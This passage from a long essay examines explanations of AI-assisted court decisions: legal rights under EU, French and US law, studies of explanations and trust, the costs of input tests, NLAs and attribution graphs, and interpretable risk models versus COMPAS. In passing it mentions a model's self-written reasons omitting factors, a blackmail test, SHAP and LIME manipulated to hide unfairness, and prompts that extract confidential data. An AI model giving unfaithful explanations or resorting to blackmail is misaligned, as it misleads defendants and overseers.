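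The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By that standard, "2·2 + 0 − 1 = 3" would fail as an explanation of the small network, and so would a printout of the bail model's 700 trillion multiplications. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, so a counterfactual explanation might meet the standard.

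A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The right described in the judgment could be very useful to a defendant, but he probably can't rely on it. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the GDPR's right covers only fully automated decisions, whereas most AI in courts assists a judge. An earlier ruling of the Court of Justice, *SCHUFA* (2023), slightly broadens what counts as an automated decision. It includes a credit score if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it, and a litigant in a civil case might argue that a judge had drawn strongly on an AI's output. The right is harder still to use in bail cases, because the GDPR doesn't apply when police and criminal courts process data to prosecute crimes. A separate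 EU directive does, but it mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble.

### Rules for courts and public authorities

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and phased in over several years, comes closer to the bail case. Its Article 86 covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law, as Metikoš and van Domselaar explain. A person affected by a decision made using such a system can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article also covers some police systems, including certain tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend, although EU or national law can make exceptions.

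The duty falls on whoever uses the system, so a court that bought its bail model from a developer would have to explain the role of something it didn't build. This may be easier than it sounds, because the explanation must cover the main elements of "the decision", and the decision is the judge's. A court might say that the model processed the file and recommended detention, that the judge gave this some weight, and that she ordered detention because of two missed hearings. It is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 86 if the defendant's postcode had influenced the model's recommendation. According to the Act's preamble, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and this one would omit the postcode's influence, which the defendant would need to know about.

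French law is stricter in one respect. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council required the authority to understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it had been applied to them. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

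The ban on self-revising algorithms wouldn't apply to the bail model, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Explaining the model "in detail and in an intelligible form" would be harder. Nothing obviously meets both requirements, since the full calculation is detailed but not intelligible, and the two sentences are intelligible but not detailed. However, the decision concerns administrative authorities, and French law treats courts separately. A court may not base a ruling that involves judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates that person's personality.

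### Eric Loomis's risk score

In the best-known American case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his high risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program whose accuracy researchers dispute. Nobody in the courtroom could explain the rating, and the company treated how it weighted the inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating without knowing how the program had calculated it.

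In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who had challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing. It noted that he could check the answers about his own history that went into the score. But it limited how judges may use such scores. A judge can't use one to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and she has to state other factors that independently support the sentence. The report that contains the score must warn her of its limits, including that the company keeps the weighting secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

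The court replaced an explanation of the score with a warning and a demand for independent reasons. This protects a defendant if the judge would have reached the same result without the score. It does little for the defendant with a disconnected phone, whom network B recommends detaining because he is poor. His two missed hearings are in the file, so a judge who trusted the recommendation could cite them in good faith as independent support. Telling whether the score influenced her would require knowing what she would have decided otherwise. A court could get some evidence of this by having judges record a provisional decision before they see the score, but *Loomis* doesn't require that.

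### General or specific, faithful or plausible

None of these laws specifies exactly what an explanation should contain, so Metikoš and van Domselaar ask what contesting a decision is for. Some value it because it corrects errors, and others because it respects people, either as rational individuals who can answer the case against them or as members of a community whose standing depends partly on how institutions treat them. The purpose one chooses affects the answers to three practical questions.

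**Should the explanation be general or specific?** ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes, gives users only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to assess whether a case has a legal basis and instructs the model to give specific reasons. Many legal scholars think specific explanations are more useful for contesting a decision. This seems right, because a defendant can't dispute an entry in his court record if the explanation describes only how the system reads records in general. But INACIA's model writes its reasons itself, and a model's explanation of its own output can leave out factors that changed the answer.

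**Must the explanation be faithful, or is a plausible approximation enough?** If contestation exists to correct errors, an approximation might be enough as long as it leads people to the errors. The one-sentence rule for the small network would let a defendant spot a wrongly entered court date, even though it omits one path through the network. If contestation exists to respect the defendant as a rational person, a false explanation seems worse, because he would spend his hearing rebutting reasons that played no part in the decision. The Court of Justice's reference to principles "actually applied" also favours faithfulness, at least for decisions under the GDPR.

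**Should a court use a more interpretable system even if it is less accurate?** On the error-correcting view, the answer depends on how many errors go uncorrected. Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 10 of every 100 defendants, and one of those 10 can prove the error. A simpler model is wrong about 12, but its errors are easier to see, and four of the 12 can prove them. The opaque model leaves nine uncorrected errors and the simpler one leaves eight, so the simpler one does better despite being less accurate. If only two of the 12 could prove the error, the simpler model would leave 10 and do worse. Someone who cares mainly about respect might prefer the simpler model in both cases.

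Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards the relational view, which stresses how institutions treat people, because it draws attention to whether the right to an explanation works in practice. This is a sensible test for a defendant without a lawyer, who might receive a faithful, specific explanation on the morning of his hearing and have no time to use it.

### Do explanations make people trust a ruling?

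An explanation can change how people feel about a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* summarises a study by researchers at two Dublin universities, in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read about how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

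On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them fairly. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

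The two kinds of explanation had almost the same effect on appeals, which suggests that people were responding to the courtesy of being told anything, rather than using the explanations to judge whether the ruling was right. A general account of how the AI works would not have helped them do that, because it contains nothing about their own case. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in policing. Explanations of any form raised trust, and the paper suggests that citizens may be responding more to the effort to explain than to the content.

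Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap shrinks if the AI's decisions are easier to interpret or if it gives people a hearing. A court can therefore seem fairer without explaining its decisions. Esch (2025) studied 929 people's reactions to an AI that allocated resources and found no overall effect of transparency. Whether the outcome favoured them mattered most. The Dublin study couldn't compare favourable and unfavourable outcomes because its participants all imagined losing.

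These studies also can't tell us whether people trust true explanations more than false ones, because a participant sees only the text.

### Are fewer appeals a good result?

A court might welcome fewer appeals because each one takes time and money, and because a losing party who accepts a fair ruling can get on with their life. But appeals also correct mistakes, so whether fewer appeals are good depends on whether the people who stop appealing had received correct rulings or mistaken ones.

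Suppose a court detains 100 people on a model's advice, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. These invented figures compare three policies:

| Explanation | Appeals by the 80 rightly detained | Appeals by the 20 wrongly detained | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Soothing but uninformative | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Accurate and usable | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the number of appeals. The accurate one helps people see whether they have a case, but the soothing one discourages everyone equally, so two more people with good grounds for appeal stay in jail without challenging the decision. A court that counted only appeals would call both policies successful.

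The Dublin results fit the second row at least as well as the third. Participants had no court record to compare with the explanation, so they had no way to tell that a ruling was mistaken. Real defendants know things about their own cases, so some might notice an error when they read an explanation, and their intention to appeal could then go up.

A false explanation could do more harm than the soothing one in the table. If a court tells a defendant that the decision was based on his missed hearings when it was actually based on his postcode, he may drop a good appeal or build it on the wrong point. Even a careful judge would then be considering hospital letters about the missed hearings and would not examine the role of the postcode.

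### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Researchers have directly tested whether explanations help people use an AI's advice, though mostly outside courts. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, and their answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the advice and a confidence score.

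Showing people a model's actual formula doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Only some of them could see how the model calculated its prediction. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, those who could see the calculation were worse at correcting for it. The researchers think the extra detail overloaded them. The formula was entirely faithful, so faithfulness alone isn't enough to help a reader find errors.

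Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested which exit was correct and was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. When checking still took a lot of work, explanations made little difference.

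An explanation of a bail recommendation can include facts that are easy to check, even though nobody can look up whether a defendant would have fled if released. Suppose the explanation is "The record shows missed hearings on 3 March and 9 April, and without either one the model would have recommended release." The defendant can compare those dates with his own memory and papers, and if he was in hospital on 9 April, he knows what to tell his lawyer. "The model considered your overall history and found a high risk" might reassure him just as well, but it gives him nothing to check.

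The judge can check the dates against the court record, and a clerk can delete an entry and run the model again, but the judge doesn't know where the defendant was on 9 April unless somebody tells her. If only the judge receives the explanation, she could miss an error that the defendant would have caught in seconds.

No one knows how often this would happen in a working court. *AI and justice* (Nuffield Foundation, 2026), a review of AI evaluations in UK justice, found no study of what happened to people whose cases were handled with AI by a court or other justice body. Evaluations often measured efficiency and how well a tool did its task, but much less often whether the people affected understood the decision or were treated fairly.

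## What would explanations cost a justice system?

A clerk can rerun the bail model on an edited case file for a few cents. But someone has to choose the edits, check the explanation and go through it with the defendant, and that work may cost much more than the computing.

Munch and Bjerring (2024) argue in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* that explaining automated decisions to the people they affect can be prohibitively expensive, which they call the cost problem. An organisation pays fixed costs to build and maintain a system that produces explanations, and variable costs each time it fits an explanation to a particular person. In their example, a hospital uses an algorithm to classify tumours and SHAP to show how much a tumour's size and density contributed to the result. Most patients can't interpret a SHAP chart, so a specialist has to explain it in terms each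 patient understands and leave out details that would overwhelm them. Munch and Bjerring think this labour is the main source of the cost, though they give no figures.

Much of this also applies in court, since a defendant is no better prepared than a patient to read a table of SHAP values. Unlike most patients, he may already have a lawyer who can help. But while a patient and his doctor want the same thing, a prosecutor may dispute the defendant's explanation, and then both sides may need experts.

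Munch and Bjerring also worry that high costs could weaken the case for a right to an explanation. That worry seems less serious in criminal courts, which already provide expensive protections, such as trials, for people they might jail.

### The price of one case file

The prices in this table are all assumptions, chosen as round numbers so that a reader can easily replace them:

| Item | Assumed price |
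| --- | --- |
| Text that a language model reads | $5 per million tokens |
| Text that a language model writes | $20 per million tokens |
| Clerk | $50 an hour |
| Defence lawyer | $100 an hour |
| Judge, including support staff | $200 an hour |
| Technical expert | $300 an hour |
| One person's day in jail | $150 |

**Input tests.** Each run of the bail model on a 10,000-token file costs 5 cents. If a program divides the file into 200 passages and deletes each in turn, the 200 runs cost $10. A language model can turn the results into a short explanation for another cent or two. If we also assume that a clerk spends 15 minutes checking the explanation, the total is about $22.50.

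To catch facts that appear twice, the program could delete each pair of passages in turn, which would take 19,900 runs and cost about $1,000. But a clerk who notices a repeated fact can delete both mentions in a single run, which costs 5 cents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens per activation. At that rate, an NLA describing the whole file at one layer would write 5 million tokens, or about 3.25 million words, and cost $100. If a clerk reads 250 words a minute, reading them all would take 217 hours and cost more than $10,800. A language model could read and summarise them for about $25, but its summary might add errors.

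The court could save money by generating descriptions for only a random sample of tokens. Descriptions of 50 tokens would cost 50 cents, and a clerk could read them in 65 minutes. But if the defendant's postcode appears in a passage of 20 tokens, a sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A 90% chance would require sampling about 1,100 tokens, and the clerk would need 24 hours to read the descriptions. The real odds may be better, because activations at later tokens can also carry information about the postcode. But in the blackmail test, samples of 50 tokens often missed suspicion that the model had stated openly.

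**Attribution graphs.** Labelling the graph for a short prompt takes an expert one to two hours, which would cost $300 to $600 at the assumed rate. If only about a quarter of the graphs give satisfying insight, as in Lindsey and colleagues' work, each useful one might cost $1,200 to $2,400. Automatic labelling could greatly reduce this. No comparable figure exists for a 10,000-token file, so the table gives the cost of a graph for one short extract.

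| Method | Computing | Human work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete each of 200 passages; clerk checks the explanation | $10 | $12.50 | $22.50 |
| NLA on every token; language model summarises; clerk checks | $125 | $12.50 | $137.50 |
| NLA on every token; clerk reads everything | $100 | $10,833 | $10,933 |
| NLA on 50 tokens; clerk reads everything | $0.50 | $54 | $54.50 |
| Attribution graph of one short extract | Not counted | $300–600 | $300–600 |

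On these assumptions, Munch and Bjerring are right that labour is the main cost in every row except the second, where a language model does the reading. Labour's share of the cost also grows as computing gets cheaper. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Another 60% fall would cut the computing cost of the input tests from $10 to $4 and raise the clerk's share of the total from 56% to 76%.

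These figures don't include the cost of going through the explanation with the defendant. Assuming a lawyer spends half an hour on this, it adds $50, more than twice the cost of producing and checking the explanation.

For a file of 100,000 tokens, running an NLA and deleting passages would each cost $1,000. The NLA would have ten times as much text to write. Deleting passages of the same size as before would take ten times as many runs, each on a file ten times as long. The court could keep the cost of the deletion tests to $100 by dividing the longer file into only 200 passages, but it would then learn less precisely which facts mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

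### Building the explainer

An NLA must be trained before it can describe anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one for Google's Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. During this stage, the fraction of variance that the NLA explained rose from 0.38 to 0.71.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and that the median advertised price was $3.53. A comparison by IntuitionLabs gives higher list prices, including $6.88 an hour from Amazon without an advance commitment. At these rates, the 576 hours would cost between about $1,580 and $3,960.

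If the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, training an NLA for the 70-billion-parameter bail model would take about 1,490 hours and cost $4,100 to $10,300. That is 4 to 10 cents per case, assuming 100,000 cases. Even if the figure were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of using the NLA. But this estimate covers only one successful run of one training stage. The court or its supplier would also have to pay for the initial training on summaries, failed attempts and the engineers' salaries, which could easily exceed the rent.

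An NLA also reads only one layer, and the court might need a new NLA whenever the developer updates the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs seem to work well on versions of a model with different final training, but they did not study this carefully. If the finding holds, small updates might not require a new NLA, although someone would still have to check that the old one worked.

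The price of renting processors has recently risen while the price of tokens has fallen. Kress said that customers renewing long rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper processors, the family that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 prices were still rising in late November. A court that buys tokens from a commercial service would benefit from falling prices. But it may not want to send criminal files to an outside company, and commercial services don't usually reveal the activations that an NLA needs. If the court rents processors to run its own copy of the model, its costs may be rising.

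### A hundred thousand decisions a year

Suppose a justice system uses the bail model for 100,000 decisions a year, and 30,000 of them end in detention. Both numbers are assumptions, but the costs of explaining individual cases are proportional to the caseload, so they can be scaled for a larger or smaller system.

| When the court explains | Input tests | NLA on every token, summarised | Graph of one short extract |
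| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every decision | $2.25 million | $13.75 million | $30–60 million |
| On request (assumed 10%) | $225,000 | $1.4 million | $3–6 million |
| On appeal (assumed 1%) | $22,500 | $137,500 | $300,000–600,000 |

For attribution graphs, finding enough experts might be harder than paying them. Labelling one short extract from every file would take 100,000 to 200,000 hours a year, or roughly 60 to 125 full-time people working 1,600 hours each.

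Explaining recommendations only on request is much cheaper, and medicine offers a partial precedent. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't, because their risk of error is lower and their time is more valuable. A court could similarly explain every recommendation during a new model's first months, then only when asked. But the doctors' explanations mainly help a supervisor catch mistakes, whereas a defendant needs an explanation of his own case however long the court has used the model. He may also never ask for one, particularly if he has no lawyer and doesn't know that a postcode can affect a recommendation.

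Judges' reasons cost money too. Assuming a judge spends 30 minutes writing the reasons for each detention, they cost $100 per case, or $3 million a year for the 30,000 detentions. Input tests for the same cases would add $675,000 to that, because the judge would still have to write her reasons.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out that people usually remember enough about a decision to explain it later, so a court can wait to produce an explanation until someone asks a judge for one. An AI system's designers have to plan for explanations in advance and store the information those explanations will need. A court therefore has to keep records of all the system's recommendations, even if it explains only 1% of them.

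### Costs that are harder to price

According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office found that cost and lack of resources were the main reasons organisations gave for not providing explanations. Beaudouin and colleagues divide the costs into seven categories. Where nobody can put a sum of money on a cost, they suggest scoring it low, medium or high and comparing it with the benefits. Here are rough scores for the bail model:

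| Cost | Score | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing the explanation system | Medium | Countries have different legal requirements, so one design may not suit them all |
| Lost accuracy | Unclear | None for tests on the existing model, but a more readable model might make more errors |
| Creating and storing records | Low to high | Depends on what the court keeps |
| Revealing trade secrets | Low to medium | Input tests don't reveal a model's parameters, but internal methods need access to them |
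| Conflict with security and other policies | Low to medium | Defendants might tailor their claims to the model, and records can threaten privacy |
| Less freedom in later decisions | Low | Courts usually want to treat similar cases alike |
| Slower innovation | Medium | The court may have to retest its explanations after each update |

Beaudouin and colleagues call record-keeping very costly, citing the example of a self-driving car whose recorder could store only the last three hours of data. The bail model is an easier case because it reads a fixed document. Storing every activation passed between its layers would take about 13 gigabytes per file, or 1.3 million gigabytes a year for 100,000 files. But the court can recompute the activations if it keeps the files and a copy of the model. A year's files contain only about 4 gigabytes of text, and the model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes,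 however many cases it handles.

This saving depends on the supplier letting the court keep old versions of the model. Even with the same version, a repeat run may not exactly match the original. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, tiny numerical differences in the computation could affect Claude Opus 4.6's answer. Similar differences might change the recommendation in a close bail case. The court should therefore also store the original scores for "detain" and "release", which take up almost no space.

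Keeping records can conflict with privacy law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone companies to keep connection records for up to two years. Courts already keep case files, so storing the bail model's input adds little privacy risk. Storing 5 million tokens of NLA output might add more. NLA descriptions can mention traits that a text only implies, such as a person's gender or occupation, and some of their claims are false. The court could end up storing many guesses about defendants, witnesses and employers.

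Beaudouin and colleagues count the loss of freedom in later decisions as a cost of explanations, because a rule stated in one explanation may not suit a later case. Courts already accept this loss whenever a judge gives reasons.

### When the parties disagree

An explanation that costs $22.50 to produce can lead to a dispute that costs thousands. Suppose the defence claims that the postcode influenced the recommendation and the prosecution denies it. If each side hires an expert for an assumed 20 hours, the dispute costs $12,000. If this happens in 1% of the 100,000 cases, these disputes cost $12 million a year, more than five times the cost of running input tests in every case.

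Much of that work would be repetitive. A finding on whether the model responds to postcodes would be relevant to more than one defendant, so a court could commission a single study and let every defendant use it. At an assumed 200 hours, the study would cost $60,000. It would not show whether the postcode changed the result in a particular case, but a clerk could test that for 5 cents a run.

Disclosure adds to the cost, especially if the supplier wants to protect its trade secrets. Lawyers have to negotiate who may see the model, and experts may have to work on the supplier's premises. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that input tests avoid much of this because they don't require access to the model's contents. The defence would still need some evidence that the court ran the tests properly, such as a record of each edited file and its score.

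Disputes also take time, which the defendant may spend in jail. Assuming each of the 1,000 disputes adds three days, the extra detention costs $450,000. That figure covers only the jail's expenses, not what defendants lose, perhaps including their jobs. A simple input test takes minutes, so a court could require one before the hearing and use experts only when the result is unclear.

Wrong explanations have costs that won't appear in any budget for explanations. Suppose 6,000 of the 30,000 detentions are mistaken, and a wrong explanation leads 2% of those defendants to give up an appeal they would have won. If each of these 120 people spends 60 more days in jail, the extra detention costs about $1.1 million. Having a clerk check the explanations for all 30,000 detentions would cost $375,000. With these invented numbers, the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented just over a third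 of the abandoned appeals, even if the court placed no value on the defendants' freedom.

### Letting a language model do the explaining

Munch and Bjerring propose replacing the specialist with a language model. A hospital would collect diagnoses and their SHAP values, and medical experts would write explanations that answer different patients' likely questions. The hospital would then train the model on these examples so that it could answer many patients at once.

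This turns most of the experts' labour from a variable cost into a fixed one. For the bail model, lawyers might write 2,000 example explanations, spending an hour on each. That would cost $200,000, or $2 per case over a year of 100,000 decisions. Having a lawyer spend half an hour with each defendant would cost $50 per case. The saving is large, but Munch and Bjerring think it has serious ethical drawbacks.

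One risk of plain-language explanations is discrimination. People have to tell the language model what they want to know, and those with higher socioeconomic status are on average better at doing so. A doctor may also be biased against poorer patients, but she can see when a patient looks confused, which a language model that only receives text can't do. Munch and Bjerring suggest that models able to interpret such signals may eventually help.

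A court could reduce the problem by running the same tests for everyone, without waiting for questions. It could include in each explanation whether the defendant's home, job, attendance record and postcode had changed the recommendation. These tests wouldn't cover unusual facts, such as a hospital stay, so an articulate defendant or one with a good lawyer would still have an advantage.

Fabrication is another risk. Munch and Bjerring describe a patient who is wrongly told that his disease is mainly genetic, so he doesn't change the lifestyle that is its main cause. A defendant could similarly turn down a place in a hostel because the explanation wrongly says that an address would make no difference. A language model's errors are harder to anticipate than those of well-meaning doctors, who don't invent data and whose mistakes tend to follow familiar patterns.

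Even a low error rate produces many errors at this scale. In tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the best language model misstated whether a factor had helped or hurt a person about 1.4% of the time. If that rate held for 100,000 bail explanations a year with three factors each, the explanations would misstate the effect of about 4,200 factors a year.

Munch and Bjerring propose several remedies for fabrication:

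- Train the language model on varied, high-quality examples that experts have checked.
- Have it check its claims against reliable sources, such as databases of medical research.
- Combine it with fixed rules that restrict what it can write.
- Have people review explanations that are especially important or that a program has flagged.
- Audit a random sample of the rest.

A court would do better to check claims about a bail decision by rerunning the model than by searching a database of research, which can't show what influenced a particular decision. Having people review only the important decisions may save less here, because every decision to jail someone is important. Random audits would cost less. A clerk could check 1,000 explanations in 250 hours for $12,500. That would give the court a good estimate of the error rate but help few of the defendants who received wrong explanations.

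The last risk Munch and Bjerring discuss is to privacy. Language models can repeat confidential information from their training data, and malicious users can write prompts that make them reveal it. A human specialist can also leak secrets, but she is bound by professional rules, and her employer can limit which files she sees. Munch and Bjerring suggest restricting and monitoring access to the model, and using differential privacy, a family of techniques that make it hard to infer any one person's data from a model's output. A court could also train the explainer on invented case files and give it only the current defendant's file, so that it would have no other defendant's secrets to reveal. The court would still have to remove anything in that file that the defendant has no right to see, such as a witness's address.

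### Who pays?

If defendants have to pay for their own experts, only those with money will be able to challenge the model. A defendant who can't keep his phone connected can't afford the $6,000 that twenty hours of an expert's time would cost at the assumed rate. Legal aid could pay instead, with public money.

The supplier controls the model's design, so making it pay would give it a reason to build models that are easy to test. The supplier would probably pass at least part of the cost on to the court through a higher price. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain everything could put smaller companies at a disadvantage, but also think some firms could specialise in explaining other firms' models. A specialist serving many courts could spread its fixed costs over far more cases than any one court has.

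The law can also shift costs without charging anyone directly. Courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that fails to produce information it should have kept. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest this as a fallback when an AI system can't supply an explanation. In a bail case, if the prosecution relied on a model's recommendation and nobody could rerun the model, the judge could disregard the recommendation. That would give the supplier and the court a strong incentive to keep the records, which costs much less than arguing about a decision that no one can reconstruct.

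The cost of explanations reduces what a justice system gains from using the model, whoever pays it. Suppose the model saves a judge 10 minutes per case, worth $3.3 million a year at the assumed rate. Input tests and half an hour with a lawyer for every defendant would cost $7.25 million, more than twice the saving. If only 10% of defendants asked for them, the cost would fall to $725,000, leaving about $2.6 million of the saving. 217 disputes between experts, at $12,000 each, would use up the rest.

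## Would a simpler model be a better choice than explaining a large one?

A court could avoid most of the work of explaining a large model by choosing an inherently interpretable one, meaning a model whose workings people can read without a separate explanation. The one-sentence rule for the small network would qualify if the court applied that rule instead of the network and its nine parameters.

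The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for doing this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, relies on three premises:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
2. The imitation is sometimes wrong. If it never were, it could replace the original.
3. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, a readable model can often predict as well as an opaque one.

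If all three hold, a court that explains an opaque model accepts some false explanations and gets no extra accuracy in return.

The first premise fits LIME, which builds a simple copy of the network around one case, but it doesn't fit a clerk's test. "Without the missed dates, the model recommends release" reports the model's own output on an edited file, with no copy involved. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that they don't help a judge combine a score with facts missing from the model's input. COMPAS, the risk program in the *Loomis* case, doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission in a readable score, but not in a counterfactual about missed dates.

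On the second premise, Rudin points out that a copy that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. A clerk could find those cases by comparing the two outputs. A copy that gets the right output from the wrong factors is harder to notice, and someone can cause this deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments by Slack and colleagues in which both SHAP and LIME could make an unfair model look fair on reoffending data.

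Rudin's support for the third premise is partly theoretical. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove the premise, which still needs testing.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The usual test case for this question is predicting reoffending. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in the United States use prediction software in bail decisions and sometimes in sentencing. The prediction program COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, in areas that include criminal involvement, family and personality. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the makers of COMPAS built it to help probation officers choose treatments.

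Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that predict arrest within two years:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS did. A program called CORELS, by Elaine Angelino, Rudin and others, found the list by minimising:

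share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. It can prove that no other list does better by this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018. They found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than a linear model with two inputs, and about as accurate as people with no legal training.

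Short models also reduce clerical mistakes because they need fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

But COMPAS is a weak comparison. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Matching its accuracy therefore shows that a court didn't need a secret formula, but doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. Better support comes from other studies Rudin cites, in which readable and standard machine-learning models were about equally accurate for many types of crime.

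Another problem with these comparisons is that their data record arrests instead of crimes. Police arrest some groups more readily than others, so a readable model trained on arrests can be as biased as an opaque one.

### Newer tests

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk score that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They trained new models on releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. One model, SLIM, adds up whole-number points for up to 43 characteristics. Another, CatBoost, combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

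| Model | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi, as used | 84.3% | 5.2% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 12.1% | 46.6% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| SLIM | 17.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| Lowest of 78 readable scores | 31.1% | 27.8% | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for people who reoffended and people who didn't. It is more useful here than ordinary accuracy, which would be 71% for a model that predicted nobody would reoffend. By this measure the readable score does nearly as well as CatBoost, as Rudin would expect. RisCanvi does much worse although its formula is also simple, so being simple doesn't make a model accurate. RisCanvi had learned from far fewer cases.

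The last row of the table comes from Singh and Castillo's search for other readable scores that were about as good. They found 78, and for roughly 30% of people at least one disagreed with the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for reversing a decision, and it is easy to check for when the scores are short. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, which resolves the doubt in the prisoner's favour but misses more reoffenders than SLIM does.

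They didn't test a neural network. Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, did, using survey records of 1,412 young Americans, 28% of whom police arrested again within three years. Always answering "no" would be right about 72% of the time. For language models, the table gives the best accuracy from three ways of asking:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Dolphin 3 (8 billion parameters) | 77% |
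| Random forest | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% |
| TabPFN, a network designed for tables | 70% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 70% |
| Single decision tree | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% |

The two readable models, logistic regression and the single tree, did clearly worse than the random forest, which is evidence against Rudin's third premise. Much of the gap for logistic regression probably comes from how readily it predicts an arrest. When the task is to pick which of two people is more likely to be arrested, logistic regression is right 61% of the time and the random forest 64%. Rudin would also object that both readable models were built with standard methods, not ones designed to find the best short model.

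The language models don't show much of an advantage either. Dolphin 3 was the best of 16 small models on a sample of 150 cases, so its lead over always answering "no" could be luck. TabPFN answered "no" every time. Chun and colleagues also had language models argue each case as prosecutor, defender and judge, but this barely improved on the best accuracy from simple prompts. They describe the transcripts as plausible rather than faithful explanations.

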